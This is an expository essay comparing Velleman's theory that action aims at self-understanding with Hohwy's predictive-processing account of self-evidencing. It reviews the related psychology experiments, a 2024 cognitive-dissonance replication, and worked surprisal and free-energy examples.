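# Self-evidencing in predictive processing and the aim of self-understanding in action

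## Two theories on which agents act to make sense of themselves

One theory in the philosophy of action and another in cognitive science describe agents as acting partly to make sense of themselves. In *Practical Reflection* (1989) and later work, the philosopher J. David Velleman argues that a drive for self-understanding turns mere behaviour into action. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain works by predicting its sensory input and reducing the error in its predictions. In the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's version, set out in *The self-evidencing agent*, agents perceive and act to gain evidence for their own model of themselves and the world, which he calls self-evidencing. Although Velleman writes about reasons and Hohwy about probabilities, their theories are similar enough that Hohwy's might give Velleman's a basis in natural science.

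Suppose a woman walking down a street notices that she has forgotten where she is going. She stops, although nothing blocks her way. On Velleman's theory, she stops because she no longer knows what she is doing and has a drive to do only what she can make sense of. When she remembers the pharmacy, she can think "I'm going to the pharmacy". That thought is a self-fulfilling expectation, a belief about what she will do that helps cause her to do it. On the predictive theory, her brain had been predicting the next turning and the sight of the shop front from a model in which she was on her way to the pharmacy. Once she forgets the destination, its predictions about where she will be in five minutes spread over many possibilities. She narrows them again by standing still and searching her memory, or the street, for clues.

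### Constitutive aims

A constitutive aim is an aim that behaviour must have to count as action. The standard model is belief, which philosophers often describe as aiming at truth. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, reaches this description by asking how believing something differs from other ways of regarding it as true. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that the bank is closed regards it as true that the bank is closed, and so, in a way, does someone who daydreams about it. But people assume things to frame a possibility and examine it, and they imagine things for amusement or to satisfy a wish. To believe something is to accept it in an attempt to get the truth right, so accepting it without that attempt is assuming or fantasising rather than believing.

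The attempt need not be conscious. Velleman stresses that the mechanisms that form and revise a person's beliefs can aim at the truth for her. She may not care whether a particular belief is true, and may even try to trick herself into a comforting one. But the trick has to work on faculties that are still tracking the truth, or it will produce a daydream rather than a belief.

According to Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, a type of attitude or event *A* constitutively aims at a goal *G* if and only if each instance of *A* aims at *G*, and aiming at *G* is part of what makes it an instance of *A*. His example is chess, whose constitutive aim is checkmate. A player may also want to enjoy herself or try out a risky opening, and may pass up a quick win for the sake of either. But if she pushes the pieces about with no regard to checkmate, she has stopped playing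 chess. When an adult means to lose to a child, Velleman treats the wish to lose as a second-order aim about how the game turns out. To lose at chess, the adult has to keep playing, and so has to keep pursuing checkmate, however half-heartedly.

Deriving reasons from aims requires one more premise, which Katsafanas calls Success: if something aims at *G*, then *G* is a standard of success for it, and that standard generates reasons. A chess player who aims at checkmate, for example, has a reason to make a move that brings it nearer. Constitutivism is the view that some standards bind every agent in the same way, because they follow from what it is to act.

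Many reasons depend on what a person wants. Someone who wants to see a film has a reason to go to the cinema, and someone who doesn't may have none. But a man might want his uncle's money, have no scruples and expect to get away with murder. Most people would say that he has a reason not to kill his uncle, even though sparing him would serve none of the man's desires. Internalists, in the British philosopher Bernard Williams's terms, tie all reasons to the agent's own inclinations, so they have trouble explaining why the man has this reason. Externalists allow reasons that hold whatever the agent is inclined to do, but they must justify the claim that he ought to care about them.

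Velleman thinks this is a false choice. Suppose all reasons for acting depend on an inclination that distinguishes agents from everything else. Then reasons apply only to those who have the inclination, as the internalist wants. But every agent has it, so no agent is exempt, as the externalist wants. The demands of practical reason would then be objective in the sense that *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* attributes to Velleman: they belong to the practical point of view itself, even if they are not part of the fabric of the world.

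Such an aim is hard to find, because walking to the shops, robbing a bank and taking a nap have little in common. Velleman sets several conditions on it. The aim must have content of its own. A game whose only object was "winning" would have no object, and likewise action cannot aim merely at "the right thing to do" or "what there is reason to do". The aim can't be the good, if that means more than whatever the agent happens to be after, because people sometimes do what they think is bad. It also can't be an end that the agent adopts, because only an agent can adopt ends, so it must be able to operate in a creature before the creature counts as an agent.

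Having a goal is not enough to make a movement an action either. When a child knocks a glass off the table and a hand shoots out to catch it, the movement has a goal, but the catcher sees it happen almost as a bystander would. When an older child says "catch!" and throws the glass, the same movement is an action. In 1996 Velleman identified the missing element as conscious control of one's own behaviour and called the constitutive aim autonomy. Elsewhere he describes this aim as knowing what one is doing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes it as making sense to oneself. These descriptions are closely related because, on his account, people control what they do *by* knowing what they are about to do. The aim of self-understanding, or intelligibility, is thus to do only what one can make sense of in light of one's motives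 and circumstances. Velleman compares it to looking in a mirror, where one tries to see one's face and also presents it to be seen. Agents likewise try to make sense of their conduct and also behave in ways they can make sense of.

The best-known objection to constitutivism comes from the philosopher David Enoch. He argues that whatever constitutive aim action has, someone can decline to perform actions and perform "shmactions" instead, which are just like actions except that they lack the aim. The shmagent is then not bound by the standards of agency. Katsafanas replies that the objection fails if "action" covers everything anyone does intentionally, since a shmaction would then be an intentional deed that is not an intentional deed. It succeeds if the constitutivist has tacitly assumed a richer notion of action that people can do without. This seems right. A richer notion of action makes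 it easier to derive standards from it, but also easier for an agent to opt out.

Katsafanas finds this slide in Velleman himself. For Velleman, acting well is a matter of degree, and the better reason is the one that gives the agent a better grasp of what she is doing. A bad action still aims at self-understanding but achieves only a little of it. But even if every action aims at *some* self-understanding, it doesn't follow that every action aims at as much as possible. A reader can want to know about the Second World War and be content with a popular history. Katsafanas calls this gap in the argument a severe problem. It affects more than Velleman's account of good reasons, because an aim that a little self-understanding satisfies will rule out very few ways of living.

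### Predictive processing and surprisal

Predictive processing starts from the different problem of how a brain that receives only sensory signals can find out what is causing them. Hohwy traces the answer to Ibn al-Haytham, Kant and Helmholtz, who treated perception as a kind of judgement or unconscious inference. In the modern version of this answer, the brain has a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes, including the agent's own acts, produce observations. The brain uses the model to predict the next sensory input and then computes the prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and the input that arrives.

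Suppose a man picks up a mug of coffee that he thinks he poured a few minutes ago. His model predicts warmth, but the mug feels cold. He can remove this error in two ways. He can change the prediction to fit the input, as in perception and learning, by concluding that he poured the coffee an hour ago. Or he can act to change the input to fit the prediction, by microwaving the mug so that it feels warm the next time he touches it. The brain also weights errors by how reliable it takes the signal to be, so a cold signal from numb fingers would count for less. Much of the recent work is called active inference, which extends the scheme to planning. On this view, agents choose between courses of action partly by how much each would reduce their uncertainty about what comes next.

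The quantity behind all this is surprisal, the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under a model:

$$\text{surprisal}(o) = -\ln p(o \mid m)$$

where *o* is the observation and *m* the model. If the man's model gives a cold mug a probability of 0.5, a cold mug has a surprisal of 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the model gives it a probability of 0.05, the surprisal is 3.00 nats. An observation that the model treats as certain has a surprisal of zero, and there is no upper limit as the probability shrinks.

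Writers in this field often shorten "surprisal" to "surprise", which is misleading because surprisal is a number, not a feeling. Any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million and a surprisal of about 13.9 nats, but seeing one wouldn't normally surprise anyone. Surprisal also depends on whose model is used. Being out of water has very high surprisal for a fish but is normal for a person.

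The fish example also shows why someone might think that brains keep surprisal low. An animal can survive only within a narrow range of temperature, blood chemistry, oxygen levels and other conditions. If its model gives those conditions a high probability, then keeping surprisal low over time is roughly equivalent to staying alive. A brain cannot calculate surprisal directly, because it would have to add up the contributions of every possible cause of its input. According to the theory, it instead reduces free energy, a computable quantity that is never lower than surprisal.

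Hohwy distinguishes two approaches to predictive processing. The "low road" treats it as a hypothesis about brains that gains support as it explains more phenomena. The "high road", which he takes, begins with a mathematical principle about any system that keeps itself in existence. He compares this principle to the principle of least action in physics. Observation doesn't confirm it, and evidence bears only on more detailed theories of how particular brains implement it. He finds the evidence for those theories promising but not yet conclusive. For anyone who hopes to give Velleman's theory a scientific basis, the principle has the advantage of being hard to refute, since it describes everything that maintains itself. But this means it also describes many things that are not agents, and a constitutive aim is supposed to distinguish agents from everything else.

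### What a constitutive aim would mean for an agent's goals

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine could therefore be far cleverer than any human being and care only about the number of paperclips in existence. A constitutive aim might count against the thesis, though less than it seems to, because every agent would have to have it, and goals that clashed with it would be difficult or impossible to hold. If acting means doing what one can make sense of, perhaps nobody could keep acting on a goal that made no sense to them. But Velleman's aim governs how an agent pursues its other ends rather than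 competing with them, and he accepts that people can act for ends that they think evil. Bostrom's thesis is also about intelligence, and a machine might be intelligent without being an agent in Velleman's sense, in which case it would be a shmagent that could still make paperclips.

Whether predictive processing would put tighter limits on goals depends on how the model gets its probabilities and how closely the two theories match. Is the drive to minimize surprise the same as what Velleman calls a drive for self-understanding, so that the mathematics of surprisal describes both? Does either theory imply that agents should be inactive, since an unchanging dark room holds few surprises and a person who does almost nothing has little to explain? Does either theory limit the goals an agent can have, including an artificial agent built to minimize surprise?

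## How the drive for self-understanding guides action in Velleman's theory

In Velleman's theory, the drive for self-understanding has to affect what people do, or it couldn't turn behaviour into action. But people who cry, eat lunch or walk to the pharmacy rarely do so to understand themselves, so the drive can't be their main motive. Velleman therefore describes it as a second-order motive, one that concerns how people act on their other motives.

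### From crying to having a good cry

Velleman's book *How We Get Along* (2009) begins with someone who is crying uncontrollably, gets hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. *Responses to Critics* (Velleman, 2014) explains that at first, grief alone makes her cry. She may not have noticed that she is crying, and she can't control it. Then she notices her tears and realises what she is crying about. Crying now seems to her the thing that makes sense to do, and she goes on crying partly for that reason. If she had been unable to think of anything to cry about, she would have asked herself why she was crying, and her tears would have tapered off.

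Velleman (2000), in *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy*, describes the same process for anger. Suppose a man gets angry because a colleague insults him in a meeting. His anger already inclines him to do things like raise his voice. He interprets what he feels as anger and thinks of something that would make sense for him to do, given his anger. He settles on answering back, and so expects to do it. The anger and the expectation together then cause him to answer back. The anger supplies most of the force, and the drive for self-understanding adds to it, because he will know what he is doing if he does what he expects. In ordinary language, the anger is his motive and the expectation is his intention.

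The drive can only reinforce or oppose a motive that is already there. It reinforces the grieving woman's crying, which would have gone on for a while without it. It opposes walking in the woman who has forgotten about the pharmacy, because she can still see that she is walking down the street but no longer remembers the purpose that would explain it. *Practical Reflection* gives a similar example of a walker on Fifth Avenue.

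A person can also know his motive and still be unable to make sense of acting on it. Velleman borrows an example from the psychologist Joseph Nuttin, in which a boy is tempted to lie to his parents so that he can go on holiday with his friends. The boy knows why he would be lying. But the drive for self-understanding opposes the lie unless he can fit it into his picture of himself, perhaps by telling himself a story about why this lie is different. Velleman identifies this opposition with the restraint that practical reason places on inclination. Whether it stops the boy depends partly on how much he wants to go.

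None of this requires people to spend their time thinking about themselves. Velleman thinks that most of the process is unconscious, and that practical reasoning is only the part that people notice. He compares an agent to an improvising actor who plays himself, with feelings that are real and circumstances that nobody has made up. The actor wants the performance to make sense, and he is also the audience that has to make sense of it. (Velleman goes on to derive something like a morality from the fact that people improvise together and need to make sense to one another.)

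The philosopher Phil Clark objects that the theory doesn't need a general aim. When he cooks shrimp Alfredo, he might aim only to understand what he is doing about the shrimp Alfredo, and someone mending a bicycle would have a different aim. Then there would be no single aim that all agents share, and no standard that binds them all. Velleman replies that a cook needs the general aim before he decides what to cook. While he is choosing between shrimp Alfredo and an omelette, he aims to do whichever makes more sense, and an aim that arose only with the decision to cook shrimp could not have helped him make that decision. This reply answers Clark when people choose between alternatives, but it is weaker for things they do without considering any alternative, such as scratching an itch, which Velleman also wants to count as actions.

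### Intentions as self-fulfilling expectations

Velleman defines intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations that are motivated by a desire for their fulfillment" (quoted in Richard Holton's lecture notes, *Velleman on Intention*, 2009). An intention must also include the thought that it is an expectation of this kind. Each part of the definition is needed. For example, an insomniac may correctly believe that he won't fall asleep and know that this belief is keeping him awake. His expectation is self-fulfilling, but he doesn't intend to stay awake, because the expectation isn't motivated by a desire to do so. If he had adopted the belief because he wanted to stay awake, it would be much more plausible to call it an intention.

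An agent's expectation about what she will do comes true because she wants to know what she is doing. Suppose a woman in a restaurant would be content with either the soup or the salad, and she thinks "I'll have the salad". If she then ordered the soup, she would be puzzled, at least for a moment, about what she was doing, whereas if she orders the salad, she will already know. So the drive for self-understanding inclines her towards the salad, although she had no stronger appetite for it.

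The drive for self-understanding can guide action only when a person's other motives are close enough to balanced. In *The Self as Narrator*, Velleman considers someone who thinks "I'm leaving" at the end of a day in the office. Sometimes the thought is enough to get him out of his chair. At other times he stays where he is, and the failed expectation is a case of weakness of will. Or he may want to go home so much that he would leave no matter what he thought, so "I'm leaving" is the only true thing for him to think. Even then he can usually settle whether to go straight home or have a drink on the way.

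Velleman explains weakness of will as overreliance on a kind of wishful thinking that has become a habit. Someone who thinks of herself as brave before a difficult conversation, for example, may be braver as a result. Because this works so often, she can fail to notice when it stops working and her behaviour no longer follows her thoughts.

Not everyone agrees that intending to do something involves expecting to do it. Michael Bratman gives the example of a man who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows how absent-minded he is. He doesn't believe that he will stop, since he may well cycle past, yet he still seems to intend to. Holton suggests that there might be partial intentions to go with partial beliefs, in which case the man would half expect to stop and half intend to. This keeps the link between intention and expectation, but it also means that an agent can have an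 intention while knowing rather poorly what she is about to do.

A more basic objection is that before the woman in the restaurant decides, she has no evidence that she will have the salad. She gets the evidence only by forming the belief, since the belief makes her likely to have it. So she seemingly must form the belief without justification, even if it becomes justified a moment later. Beliefs are also supposed to fit the facts, but this one brings about the fact that makes it true. If self-fulfilling expectations aren't knowledge, acting on them would be an odd way to satisfy a drive for self-knowledge.

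In *Practical Reflection*, Velleman answers that she may believe whichever she likes, because whichever she believes will come true. People usually wait for evidence because a belief without it may well be false, but here either belief would be true once she held it. She may even disregard good evidence about herself. If the waiter has seen her order soup on twenty Fridays in a row, he can reasonably expect her to order it again. But she will order the salad if she expects to, so his evidence doesn't oblige her to agree with him.

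The philosopher Rae Langton questions whether anyone could form beliefs in this way. She imagines a box containing a square of card whose colour is whatever you believe it to be. You know that the card will be green if you believe it is green, and red if you believe it is red. It is hard to see how you could get yourself to believe either. Langton also asks whether you would be right to do so, even if you could.

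The woman in the restaurant is better placed than someone in front of the box because she has motives that bear on the question. She may want something light, which makes having the salad more intelligible to her than having the soup, whereas nothing comparable makes green a more sensible belief than red. Her desire for something light makes the salad worth expecting, but it isn't meant to be her evidence that she will have it. Velleman's theory therefore requires people to form beliefs partly because of what the beliefs would bring about, and anyone who thinks that beliefs can't or shouldn't work like this will reject it. Active inference involves something similar at a lower level, since it holds that predictions about the body cause the movements that make them true.

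Velleman's answer also depends on how reliable the expectations are. A man who has resolved fifty times to get up at six, and has slept until eight on forty of those mornings, can't say that whatever he expects will come true. On Velleman's account, he isn't entitled to expect to get up at six tomorrow just because he wants to.

### What makes an action make sense

If an agent may expect any of several actions, something has to favour one of them. Velleman thinks reasons do this, and that a reason is a rationale, something in light of which the action makes sense to the agent. In his view, the woman who orders the salad is guided by a description of her action, something like "having a salad because I want a light lunch", which attracts her because it explains what she would be doing. Philosophers have usually held that her reason consists instead of the attitudes this description mentions,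 a desire for something light and a belief that salad is light. Velleman agrees that these attitudes help to make her order intelligible.

This account would be circular if the action made sense only because she had a reason for it, since her having a reason is supposed to consist in the action's making sense. Velleman addresses this problem by discussing Gilbert, a robot that the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined telling its own life story. Several subroutines compete for control of Gilbert. One would send it to the supply closet and another to the library. The winning subroutine will causally explain what Gilbert does next, so Gilbert can look for the action that would have the most satisfying explanation of this kind. People can do the same with their conflicting motives. Fundamentally, then, an action makes sense when the agent's motives would causally explain it.

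This helps anyone who wants to connect the theory to natural science, because causal explanation doesn't presuppose any facts about what people ought to do. But a reviewer of *How We Get Along* doubts that Velleman has made such facts less mysterious. If it is puzzling how the world could have standards built into it, the reviewer argues, it should be equally puzzling how agency could. The example of the robot Gilbert suggests a partial reply, since we can say what the robot is aiming at without using the word "ought". However, describing the drive in causal terms doesn't establish the further premise that Katsafanas calls Success, that anything which aims at a goal thereby has a standard to live up to.

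### Curiosity and self-awareness

Velleman also has an account of why creatures like us would have such a drive. Elisabeth Pacherie discusses it in *Conscious Intentions*, alongside two other views about what intentions are for. One, associated with Bratman, is that intentions are useful because they let people deliberate in advance and coordinate their actions over time. The other, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, is that they are useful because they give people a special kind of knowledge of what they are doing.

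In "What Good Is a Will?" (2007), Velleman suggests that intentions may be what the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called a spandrel, a feature that arises as a by-product of others rather than for a purpose of its own. His explanation needs only curiosity, a drive to understand what goes on in one's surroundings, and self-awareness, through which a creature realises that it is part of those surroundings. A creature with both will want to understand its own behaviour, just as it wants to understand the weather or the behaviour of other animals. But it can make its own behaviour, unlike the weather, easier to understand by doing something that it already understands.

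Pacherie asks what curiosity and self-awareness are good for, since knowledge that never affected behaviour would not help an animal reproduce. If curiosity evolved because animals that understand their surroundings act more effectively, then it is valuable because it helps them act, and Velleman's account looks closer to Bratman's than he supposes. This is a fair point about evolution, but the drive can still aim at understanding. In the same way, hunger evolved because eating keeps animals alive, but a hungry animal wants food rather than survival.

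A larger gap in Velleman's theory is that curiosity doesn't have to lead to action. A person who wants to understand her behaviour can wait until she has done something and then work out why. She could become very good at this and still let her other motives decide what she does. Velleman recognises that people can either explain what they have done or make sure that they don't do things unless they already know why, and he thinks that the same desire lies behind both. But his theory of action depends on the second, and curiosity doesn't guarantee that the second will be common or strong, so whether it is remains an empirical question.

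### Experiments on self-consistency

Velleman reports that philosophers have generally been unwilling to believe in a motive for doing what one understands. He thinks his arguments would be of interest even if those philosophers were right, because he would still have shown how agency is possible. He also looked for evidence that human beings have the motive, and found a predecessor in the psychologist Prescott Lecky, whose *Self-Consistency* appeared in 1945. Lecky wrote about intelligent students who can't learn to spell despite years of extra tuition. He thought that such a student had at some point accepted that he was a poor speller, and now misspelled words for the same reason that he refused to steal, which was that spelling well, like stealing, would clash with his idea of himself. Velleman considers this exaggerated but would like some of it to be true.

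Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen (1975) tested something close to it in elementary schools. They repeatedly told some children that they ought to be tidy and others that they *were* tidy, while a control group heard neither message. The children told they ought to be tidy littered moderately less at first, then went back to littering as much as the control group. Those told they were tidy improved more, and the improvement lasted. The researchers found a similar difference in arithmetic between children told they were good at it and children told they ought to be.

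A more mundane explanation is that "you are tidy" is a compliment, while "you ought to be tidy" sounds like a complaint. Joan Grusec and Erica Redler (1980) therefore compared descriptions with praise. Children won marbles in a game, and the experimenters induced them to give some to poor children. The experimenters then praised some of them for giving, told others that giving showed they liked to help people, and said nothing to the rest. Among eight-year-olds, praise and description increased later gifts of marbles equally. But when the children could give away coloured pencils, only those who had been described as helpful gave more. Neither treatment affected five- and six-year-olds, and the two worked equally well on ten-year-olds. Grusec and Redler suggested that the youngest children didn't yet understand the idea of a lasting trait, while the oldest could draw the conclusion about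 themselves from praise alone.

The psychologist Steven Sherman (1980) studied predictions instead of traits, which brings his work closer to Velleman's account of intention. He asked some people to predict whether they would volunteer for a charity, and they were later more willing to volunteer than people who had made no prediction. Predicting that they would volunteer seems to have made people more likely to do it.

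Tidiness, helpfulness and charity are imperfect evidence of a drive for self-understanding, because people also like to think well of themselves. A child who has heard that she is helpful may give away her pencils to keep deserving the description. Psychologists call this motive self-enhancement, and it is separate from wanting to be intelligible. Velleman acknowledges the problem, so he looks for cases in which people live up to unflattering descriptions.

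In an experiment of this kind, Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith (1962) asked people to pick out the schizophrenics in a set of photographs, which in fact came at random from a Harvard yearbook. Since there were no right answers, the experimenters could give whatever scores they liked. Some people received a long run of failures and then a few successes. When allowed to redo the last items, they changed more of their answers than people who had failed throughout, as though they preferred consistent failure to an unexplained improvement. This would be striking evidence for Lecky if it could be reproduced reliably, but later attempts succeeded only occasionally, and Velleman concludes that this line of research doesn't clearly show the motive at work. One suggestion is that people protect a low opinion of themselves only when they are fairly sure of it, and a few minutes of judging photographs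 may not make them sure enough.

In his research on self-verification, William Swann found that people tend to choose partners who see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unfavourable. They also find feedback more credible and remember it better when it agrees with their self-image. Self-enhancement can't explain why someone with a low opinion of himself would prefer company that shares it. But most of Swann's findings concern how people collect and interpret other people's opinions of them. Velleman points out that Lecky predicted the poor speller would actually spell badly, whereas Swann's findings show only that he might choose friends who expect him to.

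The best evidence for Velleman's purposes comes from experiments on emotion. Dolf Zillmann and colleagues (1974) had someone anger their participants, who then exercised vigorously. Participants who had to wait longer after exercising for a chance to retaliate did so more than those who got the chance soon afterwards. Zillmann thought that people who have just stopped exercising know why their hearts are racing, but a few minutes later they no longer attribute their remaining arousal to the exercise, so they take it for anger. Joanne Cantor, Zillmann and Jennings Bryant (1975) supported this explanation by finding that, for a period after exercise, people are still physically aroused but think they aren't. People who saw erotic material during that period reported more sexual arousal than people who saw it earlier or later.

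If this is right, people act partly on the anger that they think they have. Self-enhancement doesn't easily explain this, because few people feel better about themselves for being angry. The amount of arousal can't explain it either, because the people who retaliated early should have had more of it. Velleman infers that people behave consistently with their view of their own feelings. But a person who believes he is furious may instead take this as a sign that the other person treated him very badly, and hit back harder for that reason. He would then be responding to a mistaken view of the offence, without any drive to make sense of himself.

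Daniel Wegner, Robin Vallacher and colleagues (1986) manipulated how people described an action. After a clerical task, they gave participants a questionnaire that suggested either generous descriptions of what they had been doing, such as helping people to study psychology, or selfish ones, such as earning extra credit. Participants who had thought of the task in mechanical terms, such as making marks on paper, were more likely to accept these suggestions. They then showed a stronger preference for future studies advertised in the same terms, whether generous or selfish. The result fits Velleman's idea that people look for a description that explains what they are doing and then act on it. However, the experimenters measured only which studies people said they would prefer, not what they did.

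### Cognitive dissonance and its replication

The most famous evidence concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are supposed to feel when their behaviour clashes with their attitudes. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith gave people a very tedious task, then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those paid $20 still thought the task was tedious, while those paid $1 came to believe that they had enjoyed it.

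Velleman thinks a search for self-understanding explains why people paid $1 to tell a lie came to believe it. They lied because the experimenter pressured them, which people tend not to recognise. (Sherman found that people greatly underestimate how readily they will comply with requests of this kind.) For those paid $20, the money looked like an adequate explanation. Those paid $1 had none, so they supplied one by deciding that they had meant what they said. Daryl Bem argued that people felt no discomfort and were simply inferring their attitudes from their behaviour, as an observer would. Velleman replies that observers work out what someone's behaviour means only when they want to know. On his reading, Bem's theory assumes the same desire for self-knowledge that dissonance theory emphasises.

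Velleman wrote in 2014 that people's motivation to bring themselves into line with the way they have acted is "perhaps the most robust finding of social psychology", and gave cognitive dissonance as his leading example. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of cognitive dissonance so far. Induced compliance means getting people to do something that conflicts with their attitudes, as Festinger and Carlsmith did. In the version that later became standard, experimenters vary how free people feel to refuse instead of how much they are paid. The replication followed a 1983 experiment that found an enormous effect with only ten people in each group.

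Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. At most of the universities, the experimenters had two groups write arguments for raising tuition fees, which most students oppose. They reminded the first group that taking part was voluntary and asked for their agreement, but simply told the second group to begin. A third group, whose participation was also voluntary, wrote about a neutral topic. If dissonance theory is right, the first group should have become more favourable to higher fees than the second, because the second group could attribute what they wrote to their instructions.

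The results showed no sign of this. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers mean more support for the increase, students who had chosen to write averaged 2.60 and those who had been told to write averaged 2.66. This is a difference of −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), whereas earlier meta-analyses had put the effect at 0.51 and 0.81. But both groups who argued for higher fees were less opposed to them afterwards than students who wrote about a neutral topic.

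Critics of the replication pointed out that the students told to write didn't feel especially constrained. They rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9 on average, compared with 6.50 for those whom the experimenters had reminded of their choice. Perhaps both groups felt responsible for what they had written and so experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies had reported an even greater sense of freedom among people with little choice, and that researchers had still taken those studies to support the theory. Sleegers and colleagues also note that most of the earlier experiments were small, often with fewer than 25 people per group. They don't claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since they tested only one way of producing dissonance.

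The result is awkward for Velleman because his account predicts the difference that the laboratories failed to find. He holds that people change their attitudes when they lack an explanation for what they have done. Students who were told to write had an explanation, while students who volunteered to argue against their own interests did not, so the volunteers should have changed their minds more. The laboratories did find that writing in favour of higher fees makes students a little less hostile to them, but this may only mean that people find some of their own arguments persuasive, which they could do without any wish to understand themselves.

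Even a reliable dissonance effect would have supported only part of the theory. Velleman himself says that people feel dissonance too late to change what they did, so they change their view of themselves instead. His account of intention depends on people doing the reverse, fitting their behaviour to an expectation they already have. For that he has to rely on findings like Grusec and Redler's with the marbles and Zillmann's with exercise and anger, which the 39 laboratories did not set out to test.

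## How self-evidencing produces perception and action

The term "self-evidencing" comes from the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel used it in 1965 for explanations in which the event being explained is also essential evidence for the hypothesis that explains it. Hohwy's *The self-evidencing brain* adapts an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A woman looks out of her window and sees a footprint in the snow. The best explanation she can think of is that a burglar has been in the garden, so she starts to take this hypothesis seriously. If someone asks her why, she will point to the footprint. In Hempel's words, the fact that the footprint is there "forms an indispensable part of the only available evidential support" for the burglar hypothesis.

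This is circular, but normally harmless. The burglar explains the footprint, which in turn gives her a reason to believe there was a burglar. She can see the footprint without first assuming there was a burglar.

The circle becomes vicious if she uses the burglar to settle a doubt about the footprint. Suppose her neighbour says that hoaxers made it to frighten her. She can't reply that it must be a burglar's footprint because there was a burglar, since the footprint was her only reason for thinking so. She needs independent evidence, such as a broken lock. (Strictly speaking, the hoaxers are a rival explanation of a mark that really exists, whereas Hempel was worried about doubts over whether the event happened at all. The burglar hypothesis is no help against either.)

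Suppose, for example, that before looking out, she thinks the probability of a burglar is 0.1. She thinks the chance of a footprint is 0.8 if a burglar has come and 0.1 if not, since someone else may have cut through the garden. The overall probability of a footprint is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. When she sees the footprint, she can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to raise the probability of a burglar to 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47. But if she then took the burglar to confirm the footprint, and counted the footprint as evidence a second time, she would reach 0.88 without having seen anything new.

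### From hypotheses to agents

Hohwy applies Hempel's idea to the brain. The brain's generative model produces hypotheses about what is causing its sensory input. When one of these hypotheses explains the input, the input becomes evidence for the model.

Hohwy then identifies the agent with the model. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, he admits that this sounds odd. His argument relies on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, the mathematical principle behind Hohwy's "high road". According to this principle, the model represents the world, acts on it and persists through time. Hohwy thinks we can reasonably call anything that does all this an agent, at least in a rudimentary sense. There is no further person inside the head who consults the model and decides how to change it.

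If the agent is the model, then evidence for the model is also evidence for the agent's existence. Friston describes minimizing surprise as maximizing the sensory evidence for one's own existence. This goes well beyond Hempel. Evidence that a map is accurate isn't normally evidence that the map exists, and a map can be inaccurate and still exist. In Hohwy's view, an organism's model is different because it assigns a high probability to the conditions that keep the organism alive, such as a normal body temperature, so an organism whose model keeps failing is probably dying.

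This is plausible for body temperature but much less so for most of what people believe. The woman could be wrong about the burglar, and about nearly everyone else in her neighbourhood, and still live a long life. Hohwy claims only that organisms keep their prediction errors low on average over the long run, which leaves room for many mistakes. But it also means that explaining a particular thing successfully may have very little to do with whether the agent survives.

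The argument also has a sceptical consequence. The woman can answer her neighbour by looking for a broken lock, but a brain can't find independent evidence for its sensory input as a whole, because any further evidence would be more sensory input. Hohwy accepts that the theory therefore can't rule out an evil scientist who feeds the brain misleading signals. Some critics take this as a sign that the theory misdescribes the mind. Hohwy thinks people really are in this position, although the world still corrects their hypotheses whenever a prediction fails.

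### Free energy and the footprint

The footprint has a surprisal of −ln 0.17, or 1.77 nats. The woman can calculate this because she is considering only two possibilities, a burglar or no burglar. A brain has far too many to consider, so according to the theory it relies on free energy:

$$F = -\ln p(o \mid m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o, m)\,\big]$$

The first term is the surprisal of the observation *o* under the model *m*. In the second, *s* stands for the hidden causes, *q(s)* for the agent's current beliefs about them, and *p(s | o, m)* for the exact posterior, the beliefs the agent would have after applying Bayes' rule perfectly. The divergence *D* measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the exact posterior. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise, so free energy can't be lower than surprisal.

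This version of the formula seems useless to a brain, because it contains both the surprisal and the exact posterior, neither of which the brain can calculate. But free energy is also equal to

$$F = \sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(o, s \mid m)}$$

Calculating this average requires only the agent's current beliefs and the probability that the model gives to each combination of cause and observation. If the beliefs take a simple enough form, the brain can estimate the average and adjust the beliefs to reduce it, without calculating the surprisal.

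When the woman first sees the footprint, she still gives the burglar a probability of 0.1. Her free energy depends on what she does with this belief:

| Probability she gives to a burglar | Surprisal | Divergence from exact posterior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (not yet revised) | 1.77 | 0.32 | 2.09 |
| 0.47 (exact posterior) | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| 0.90 (overreaction) | 1.77 | 0.42 | 2.19 |

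On this theory, perception is moving from the first row to the second. The last row shows that she can't gain more evidence for her model simply by becoming more confident. If she becomes nearly certain that there was a burglar, she will do worse than if she hadn't changed her mind at all.

Hohwy also describes the process as a balance between accuracy and complexity, where complexity is the distance that beliefs move from their starting point. Before the woman changes her mind, complexity is zero, but her beliefs predict the footprint badly, with an inaccuracy of 2.09 nats. Moving to 0.47 adds 0.45 nats of complexity but reduces inaccuracy to 1.32, for a total of 1.77. She therefore does better by changing her mind, but only as far as the evidence justifies.

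She can't lower her free energy below 1.77 nats by revising her beliefs about this footprint, because that is the footprint's surprisal. She can prepare for future footprints by changing her model. For example, if burglaries became so common that she started from a 0.5 probability of a burglary, the next footprint would have a surprisal of only 0.80 nats. But with her present model, she can lower her free energy further only by acting so that she observes something else.

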